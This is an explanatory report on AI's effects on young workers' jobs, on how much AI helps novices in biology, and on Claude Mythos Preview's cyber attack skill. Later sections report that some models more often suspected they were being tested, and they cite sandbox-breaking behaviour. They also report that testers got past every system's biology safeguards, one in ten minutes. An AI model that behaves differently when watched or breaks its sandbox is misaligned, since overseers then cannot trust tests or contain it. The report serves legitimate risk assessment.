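O*NET, a US government database, describes each occupation as a set of tasks. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues rated how far a language model could speed up each task. A task gets 1 if the model alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's *exposure score* is the average across its tasks. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *How students and recent grads are responding to the rise of AI*, the version of this score based on GPT-4's ratings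 is the most commonly used measure in this research.

Take a receptionist with five equally important tasks. The ratings below are invented to show the method.

| Task | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft replies to written enquiries | 1 | The model needs only the enquiry and some instructions |
| Summarise messages for colleagues | 1 | The same |
| Book appointments | 0.5 | The model needs a connection to the calendar |
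| Greet visitors and sign them in | 0 | Someone has to be at the desk |
| Sort and hand out parcels | 0 | The work is physical |

The ratings add up to 2.5, so the score is 0.5. A carpenter who spends the day cutting and fixing timber would score close to 0.

A score of 0.5 does not mean that half of all receptionists will lose their jobs, because an employer with one receptionist still needs someone at the desk, while an employer with six might manage with four. Pay may rise if AI takes over the easy tasks and the remaining work requires more expertise, but it may fall if AI takes over the expert tasks.

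### The gap among young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) combined these scores with records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The three Stanford economists first released their results in August 2025 and updated them a year later. They followed the same firms, which had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure.

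The main result concerns workers aged 22 to 25. For every 100 of them employed in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, there were about 89 in June 2026, compared with about 110 in the other three groups. Employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by 11 per cent, and was 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (89 is 19 per cent less than 110).

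By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Earlier versions of the research gave headline figures of 13 and 16 per cent but used a different method, so the increase to 19 per cent is smaller than it may look.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent. Across all ages, employment grew by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6 per cent overall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses.

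The employment gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers into jobs exposed to AI, not because they dismissed more. After 2022, the rate at which young workers left these jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

The researchers also used Anthropic's data on conversations with its Claude models, which separate requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly asked Claude to do tasks, and held steady or grew where they mostly asked for help. One possible reason is that a model learns what people have written down. It has learned the textbook rules that a new accountant knows, but not the unwritten things that an experienced accountant also knows, such as which clients tend to send incomplete figures.

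### Testing other explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so they repeated the comparison, adjusting for some of these differences. The table shows how far young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind that in the least exposed fifth, among firms with records back to 2018.

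| Adjusted for | Lag, percentage points | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | 8.0 | ±11 |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate of AI's effect far more than adjusting for interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022 but make almost no difference. The education adjustment accounts for other things that may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. But if models are best at what people learn in formal education, it also removes part of AI's effect. The researchers therefore treat the estimates with and without the education adjustment as the ends of a range.

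Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic boom of 2020, then lost about 30 points by mid-2026. The first 13 points of that fall only undid the boom, which had disappeared by November 2022, but a return to normal can't explain the other 17 points.

A more serious concern is that ADP's clients may not represent the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the lag was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller lag could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and disagree most on education, health and public administration. ADP's sample also has few very small firms, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to employers outside the sample.

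Official employment records support the direction of the result. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The paper compares industries rather than occupations, so it treats a software firm's programmers and cleaners as equally exposed.

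### Remote work as a rival cause

A firm often hires a junior employee partly as an investment. At first the junior takes up a senior colleague's time, and the firm gains later, as the junior learns. Remote work can make this investment less worthwhile, because a mistake that a colleague at the next desk could spot and correct in a minute may have to wait for a call. If supervision takes longer and juniors learn more slowly, a firm has more reason to hire someone experienced.

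Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that researchers have mistaken the effect of remote work for that of AI. They used 243 million records of new hires from online CVs and 407 million job advertisements, from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The occupations suited to remote work were largely the ones exposed to AI. When occupations were ranked on each measure, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order.

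Exposure to remote work and exposure to AI each predicted the decline in junior hiring when analyzed separately. When the researchers included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they couldn't distinguish from zero. Their estimates imply that by 2025, about 1 in 20 financial analyst hires had shifted from junior to senior people, relative to hiring of construction carpenters.

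The calculation can separate the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring only because some occupations are exposed to one and not the other. Bank tellers mostly have to work on site, but a model could do much of their paperwork. Family therapists can work by video, but their job has relatively low AI exposure. If junior hiring fell among therapists but not tellers, remote work would be the better explanation.

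Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, found in their payroll data that young workers' employment grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher, even among occupations that people can't do from home. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of junior hires. The disagreement may come from the data, since one team identified juniors by age and the other by position and work history. Remote work also doesn't readily explain why young workers did worse specifically where people hand tasks over to AI.

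One point about timing supports Lambert and Schindler. The economist David Deming notes in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (2026) that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Deming also suggests that the two causes, remote work and AI, may be connected, because remote work had already put routine office tasks into a form machines could read.

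Lambert and Schindler measured juniors' share of hiring, so their method would miss an AI effect that reduced junior and senior hiring equally. They say that their evidence doesn't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

### Looking for unemployed graduates

If AI is closing off entry-level jobs, more new graduates might be out of work. Fairlie and Wu (2026) checked this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. They compared unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, because the rate for this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

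They found that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly in 2026 compared with the previous four years, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking, or had not started, raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either. They did find some link between unemployment and occupations that allow remote work.

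This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the summer of 2026, but weaker evidence against a slow decline, because any effect that had built up since 2022 would also be present in the earlier summers. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café also counts as employed.

*Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026), which the Census Bureau published in September, scores college subjects by the AI exposure of the occupations that graduates usually enter. It reports that initial employment of graduates in the most exposed subjects fell by five percentage points and their earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. This method can detect a fall in earnings even if base pay within each occupation stays the same.

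Newer Canadian figures, by contrast, suggest that AI is not the main cause of weak youth hiring there. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that Statistics Canada compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in jobs that AI might replace. However, this age group includes teenagers working in shops as well as new graduates, so a change that affected only the graduates might not show up in these figures.

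### When many occupations are exposed at once

Suppose a postal service buys a task-specific machine that reads handwritten addresses. The clerks who used to type in the addresses can look for other office work, because the machine can't keep accounts or answer complaints. But if a company uses a general-purpose model to answer customers' emails, other employers can use the same model for bookkeeping or scheduling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list office clerks, bookkeepers and receptionists among the jobs with relatively high exposure to AI, and a displaced customer service worker might well apply for those jobs.

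In November 2022, the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI employed about 57 per cent of the workers aged 22 to 25 in the payroll sample. The decline in those occupations reduced this age group's total employment by about 6 percentage points, and growth in less exposed occupations has so far offset about 4 of those points. The figures don't show whether the same people moved between occupations or how much pay they lost.

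*Displacement Is Endogenous* (October 2026) simulates what could happen if AI also competed for those other jobs. Simulated firms with 250 positions could fill openings with people or with AI at 70 per cent of the human wage. AI's arrival left about 12 fewer people in work, even though the firms expanded and nearly all dismissed workers found another job at some point. When dismissals were prohibitively expensive, AI still reduced employment by 5 people, because it took openings that people would have filled. The numbers depend on the assumptions and are not a forecast, but they illustrate why protecting existing staff may not protect applicants.

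New kinds of work could eventually employ more people. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which uses records of American firms since 1978, gives a possible reason why job losses appear before job creation. If this is right, early figures will make automation look worse than it later turns out to be.

Generality also makes the effect harder to measure, because researchers need a comparison group that AI has not affected. The Economic Policy Institute, in *Class of 2026*, notes that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, and infers that AI is probably not the cause. That inference is weaker if young people without degrees are also exposed to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap between more and less exposed jobs in occupations with few graduates.

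A company that sells a product for answering email can foresee whose work the product will do. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model can't, but can score the model's abilities against every occupation before release. These scores indicate where to look for lost work, though the developer can't predict from them how many people employers will stop hiring.

### A loss with no incident

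By August 2026, Irene Chang had an engineering degree from Georgia Tech and had sent about 450 job applications and had some 19 interviews without receiving an offer, according to KERA News, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). She thinks AI may be part of the reason, but she has no way to find out which of those employers, if any, would have hired her without it. Alvi Choudhury, by contrast, knows which day police arrested him and which software picked out his photograph.

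Employers may not know whether AI is the reason they left a post empty, since a manager might have a tight budget, slow sales and a new chatbot all at once. Suppose that 1,000 firms that each hired ten graduates a year now hire nine. There are 1,000 fewer openings a year, but no firm has dismissed anyone, and a drop from ten to nine is normal for any single firm. An incident database, which collects reports of particular events, would have nothing to record.

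The loss shows up only in comparisons of large groups of workers over several years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the gap in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out.

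## Biology: how much AI helps a novice or an expert

A biology student can ask a general-purpose model why an experiment failed, and someone who wants to make a biological weapon can ask the same model for similar help. Biologists call knowledge and tools *dual-use* when they can serve both legitimate research and weapons development. The harm requires a malicious person but not a fault in the model. A developer could foresee it from the model's skill in biology, but not from its purpose as a general assistant.

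How much that skill matters depends on everything else the person has to do. To carry out a biological attack, someone has to form the intent, make a plan, obtain what the plan requires, succeed in the laboratory and release the result, and they can fail at any stage. Suppose a person who already has the intent has an even chance at each of the other four stages. They would complete the attack about 6 times in 100, and a model that made the planning certain to succeed would double that to about 12. If their chance in the laboratory were 1 in 100, perfect planning would still double their overall chance, but only from 1 in 800 to 1 in 400. Researchers therefore want to know how much a model helps with the laboratory work, as well as with the plan.

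### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. The questions did not test whether a beginner could do the work with such a model's help.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to groups by chance so that the groups are alike on average. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They all had four hours of training in using AI models before the researchers assigned the groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.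 These models ran without the classifiers that developers use to detect and block dangerous requests. The other 76 participants had only the internet. Both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

The participants worked without guidance on five tasks that stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus in the trial is not known to cause disease. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. Before the trial began, the researchers registered success at all three core tasks as their main measure.

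Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

So few people succeeded that the trial could not reliably detect even a sizeable effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the lower rates they saw, a trial of this size had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

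Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that a novice with a model was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as a novice with the internet alone, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 novices in 100 could do such a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28 could do it with a model, but the number could plausibly be from 15 to 52.

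The trial therefore leaves open whether models give a moderate benefit. A doubling is well within the interval, but the results are also compatible with no benefit, or with models hindering people. The trial counts against a fivefold increase. The researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the analysis they had planned.

There were other signs of modest help. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The model group also finished one task about six days sooner on average. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the organisation that ran the trial, concludes with some confidence that there was no large effect. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. As the weeks passed, people with models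 came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

### Writing a plan and carrying it out

Novices do much better on written tasks when they have a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote *protocols*, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for work with viruses. Some used a model and others used only the internet. The model group had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. The institute scores protocols out of ten, and a score below five means something essential is missing. It also carried out selected protocols in a real laboratory to check the scores.

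Having 4.7 times the odds of success means being less than 4.7 times as likely to succeed. Suppose 20 in 100 people write a feasible protocol with the internet alone, so the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, which corresponds to about 54 people in 100, or 2.7 times as many. That is still far from the laboratory trial's main result, an odds ratio of about 0.8, which slightly favoured the internet group.

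*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also found a large benefit. Novices worked on biology problems at a computer, sometimes for up to 13 hours. With models, they were about four times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts also tried. The study was small, with 57 participants, most of whom did only one task.

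| Study | What the novices did | Estimated help from models | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | A typical laboratory task | 1.42 times as likely to succeed | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Wrote a protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible one | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solved problems at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |

The three measures differ, so the sizes are not directly comparable, but only the laboratory estimate is compatible with no effect.

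The most obvious reason for the gap is that a novice can hand in the model's answer to a written problem but has to do laboratory work themselves. Some of that work depends on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. For example, someone can write correct instructions for parking a car and still be unable to park well. Video may also teach this kind of skill better than text, which would explain the votes for YouTube.

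Small errors also compound, so a beginner can fail most of the time even with feasible instructions. If a procedure has ten steps and a beginner gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, all ten will go right in only about 11 per cent of attempts.

Novices may also get less help from a model than a tester does. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, using the right technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so some novices must have ignored good answers or made them worse. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have got them better advice.

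Some evidence suggests that the gap is smaller than the trial implies. The UK AI Security Institute says that in its internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in one of their tasks and did not find it. Even if the pattern exists, it could be because hard-working people both ask more questions and take more care in the lab.

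### Bad advice or inexperienced hands

In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes their findings on one of the core tasks, which began with a choice of materials and method that participants could make entirely at a computer.

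The notebooks weaken the evidence that practical skill was the obstacle. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group had requested the right materials but only 12 succeeded, so the rest appeared to have failed at the bench. The notebooks show that many people had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. The 12 successes are 41 per cent of those 29, compared with 21 per cent of the 56.

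The models had often given wrong advice about this choice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. A practical obstacle remains, because 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices still failed. The 41 per cent success rate in this group might also overstate how well the others would have done with the right materials, since people who spotted those materials may have been more careful in general.

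How long the obstacle will last depends on why novices failed. If the models were wrong, better models will remove the obstacle without anyone becoming more skilled, but better advice will help less if novices lacked practice. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on inexperience as a barrier in either case, because people can learn basic laboratory skills. They also work at SecureBio, so the two pieces are not fully independent.

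### No comparable trial with 2026 models

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The best measurement of how much AI helps in practice therefore comes from tests of models that developers have since replaced several times.

The delay has practical causes. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a METR account by one of the people who ran it. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running. A company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and selling it, too little time for an eight-week trial. METR proposes running such trials about every six months and using quicker written tests in between.

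Written tests are losing some of their value too. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in existing biology tests no longer help distinguish between models. A few hard tasks still do, and recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The increase in risk would be smaller than the laboratory uplift because laboratory work is only one stage in causing an outbreak, and some outbreaks would happen without AI.

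There is even less evidence from trials with experts. According to METR, this is partly because teams of experts are hard to recruit and success is difficult to define when the task is to invent something new. With novices, the tester can compare the result with an established procedure.

Experts may nevertheless be the more important case, because they already have the practical skill that novices lack. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases and notes that the company acted voluntarily. Legitimate research can require the same information, so the cases do not show that any of the scientists wanted a weapon. A classifier that reads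 only the request will also have difficulty distinguishing legitimate research from weapons development.

### Narrow tools with dangerous abilities

A model can be dangerous without being good at everything. In 2022, researchers used a drug-discovery tool to look for poisons. Such a tool proposes new molecules and scores them, normally giving lower scores to those that are likely to be poisonous. The researchers reversed that part of the scoring, and the tool generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a Japanese article on AI and biological weapons from MIT Technology Review.

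These were chemicals, not living organisms, and the tool had only predicted that they would be toxic. Someone would still have had to make them. But the experiment showed that a specialised tool's intended purpose can directly suggest how to misuse it. A tool designed to avoid poisons needs some way to identify them, and anyone who can change its objective can use it to find them.

More recently, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for *bacteriophages*, viruses that infect bacteria. Evo 1 and Evo 2 are *genome language models*, which learn from genetic sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Of nearly 300 designs, 16 produced viable viruses, according to the research team. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes this as the first time that generative AI had helped compose a complete, working genome.

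About 5 per cent of the designs worked, which is low by engineering standards but may be enough for a laboratory that can test hundreds. The result shows that a tool that cannot chat or write software can do part of the design work for a new virus. Experts built and tested the viruses, so the result does not show that a novice could do the same. It also does not show that the models could design a virus that infects people.

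General-capability risk can therefore arise in a narrow tool as well as in a chatbot, and looking only for very large models could miss it. Hindustan Times points out that a relatively small model can become capable in biology if its developers train it on detailed biological data, whereas the abilities of general-purpose models tend to grow with computing power and data. Rules for general-purpose models also may not cover such tools. EU law faces this problem with the protein model ESM3.

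A design tool is most useful to someone who can already judge its output and build the result, while a chatbot can explain things to a beginner. An agent could run the design tool for the beginner. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models released up to October 2025, agents could do parts of one kind of genetic design but struggled to complete it from start to finish.

### Anthropic's thresholds for known and novel weapons

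Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons.

Anthropic publishes its judgements in *system cards*, documents that describe how it tested a model and what it found. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, a view it held "with some uncertainty". It reached the same conclusion three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

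The CB-1 judgement need not conflict with the laboratory trial, which found no clear benefit for novices. The trial used models from 2025, and a company can treat a threshold for safeguards as met without proof of uplift. If a company waited for a trial to show large uplift before strengthening its safeguards, the model might already have been on sale for a year. METR's account recommends building safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

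Anthropic made its latest judgement in November 2026, when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card on an exercise in which participants used the model for two difficult scientific projects, one on bacteriophages and the other on rare earths, a group of metals. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, while the work done with Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4 days unaided. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

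The reports were still weak as plans, and none so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. According to the system card, the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. This supports the view that the model speeds experts up without replacing them. However, graders and participants only estimated the time savings, which is less reliable than comparing them with similar teams working without the model.

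Anthropic's wording of its CB-2 threshold determines whether a model can cross it by speeding experts up or only by replacing them. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from a website that tracks changes in companies' documents, reports that the earlier wording covered helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording, which Anthropic calls a clarification, requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. A model that greatly speeds up a competent team might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, yet placed it below CB-2.

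Thezvi agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but objects that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed it. Without such a standard, each new model can be slightly better than the last and never quite cross the threshold.

### What rests on Anthropic's word

Anthropic sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed them, though it does take outside advice. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. But outsiders can't repeat the exercises behind the CB-2 judgement from a published summary. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the judgement depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. As far as the group knows,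 Anthropic introduced its newest automated test for CB-2 in May 2026.

The tests may also be less informative than they look. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the version with stricter safeguards, more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

Anthropic's claims about its safeguards also rest partly on its own word. Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, and vetted scientists can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic says that in its early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. It also says that the newer model's safeguards are just as robust, which is harder to check because a dangerous request that gets through may leave no visible sign.

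Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the company's biology classifiers were off for 11 months in conversations with contractors. Anthropic made the failure public in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which also gives a less favourable verdict than the one from February. A company has little reason to invent a failure like this, so the admission is more credible than a favourable claim would be. The failure also shows that a safeguard can work as designed and still not cover every route to the model.

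In independent tests, the UK AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards of every AI system it examined. Its experts needed ten minutes to get past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past those of another system released six months later. Such safeguards can delay an attacker, but they offer little protection when a model's weights can be downloaded.

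Britain has since announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, whose aims include preventing AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The lab could give outsiders a better way to check companies' claims. According to Hindustan Times, the government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million.

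## Cyber attack skill in Claude Mythos Preview

A computer intrusion takes place entirely on computers, so a model with network access can carry out the steps itself, whereas someone who plans a biology experiment with a model still has to do the laboratory work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives this as one reason threats have emerged faster in cybersecurity than in other fields. Another is that AI training favours skills that are easy to check, and a computer can check code by running it.

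On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it would not sell the model to the general public, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It was the first time the company had published a system card for a model that the public could not buy.

### A skill that came with coding

Anthropic intended Mythos Preview for as broad a range of uses as earlier Claude models, and lists software engineering, reasoning, office work and research assistance among its strengths. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributes the model's cyber capabilities to "its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks.

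Outsiders can't check that claim, because Anthropic does not publish the training data. The claim is also only about special exercises, and the model could have learned about security from the public web pages in its training data, many of which presumably discuss it. Still, if the claim is right, a company can't avoid the skill just by leaving such exercises out.

Nobody could have predicted hacking skill from a purpose like "help with software and office work", but earlier models had shown some signs of it. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser, though it turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic made that task into a test, and Mythos Preview succeeded far more often. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had since repaired, and the test left out some of the browser's protections. But Mythos Preview also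 beat the earlier models when the testers removed those two flaws.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks from the flaws it found. ExploitGym, an academic test, contains 898 flaws that developers have already repaired. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them in the intended way, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Anthropic ran both models itself, with a two-hour limit and some security protections switched off.

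The difference between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them matters to a dispute about how unusual the model is. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, rejects the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The post gives no figures for this comparison, but Anthropic also says that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws. The large gap in ExploitGym is in exploiting vulnerabilities, which Schneier's objection doesn't address.

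### Access for defenders

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure it would not damage the company's own systems. Over the following weeks, the company used the model to look for previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says it found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old.

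Anthropic then offered the model to eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Under the programme, Project Glasswing, they could use it only for cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI was preparing a similar model and would also limit access to a few companies.

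Anthropic's classifiers monitored the partners' requests for signs of misuse but did not block them. As in biology, a classifier can't easily tell legitimate requests from dangerous ones, so Anthropic relied on choosing who could use the model. That works only as long as each partner keeps its access secure and its employees follow the terms.

Anthropic's safety policy did not require any of this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic had no capability threshold for cyber attacks. An earlier version of the policy said that the right threshold was still unclear, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. Anthropic chose to withhold the model, but the policy would also have allowed a release.

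Access has since widened. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. That month Anthropic also published a system card for two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It judged their cyber safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible to break. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer requests blocked.

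### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it. The testers began with short puzzles in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. But each puzzle tests only one or two skills, while a real intruder has to combine many over hours or days.

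AISI therefore built a *cyber range*, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to The Decoder, the network has about 20 machines, and the model starts without login details and must reach a protected database. The testers let each run use up to 100 million *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

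The table gives the results. The 95 per cent interval shows which long-run success rates are reasonably compatible with the outcomes of ten runs.

| Model | Runs completed | Interval for the true rate | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | – |
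| GPT-5.5, earlier count | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% | – |
| GPT-5.5, later count | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | – |

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, has two rows because the sources report different results. The Decoder and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* report 2 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also covers the newer version of Mythos Preview, reports 3 of 10 and does not explain the change.

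A difference of one success means little when the intervals are this wide. If GPT-5.5's true success rate were 2.5 per cent, ten runs would produce two or more successes about one time in 40. If it were 56 per cent, they would produce two or fewer about as often. Two successes in ten are therefore compatible with a model that rarely completes the attack and with one that completes it more than half the time.

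The same caution applies to comparisons between models. If Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview were equally good and three of their twenty runs succeeded, all three successes would come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The newer version's six successes against none are much harder to attribute to chance, because the same calculation gives odds of about 1 in 185. The average number of steps also helps, because it uses information from failed runs.

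A model's completion rate can rise quickly even if the model improves only slightly at each step. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that got each one right 96 per cent of the time would complete 27 per cent of its runs, and one that got each right 98 per cent of the time would complete 52 per cent. Real steps differ in difficulty, but a model that completes twice as many attacks isn't necessarily twice as skilled.

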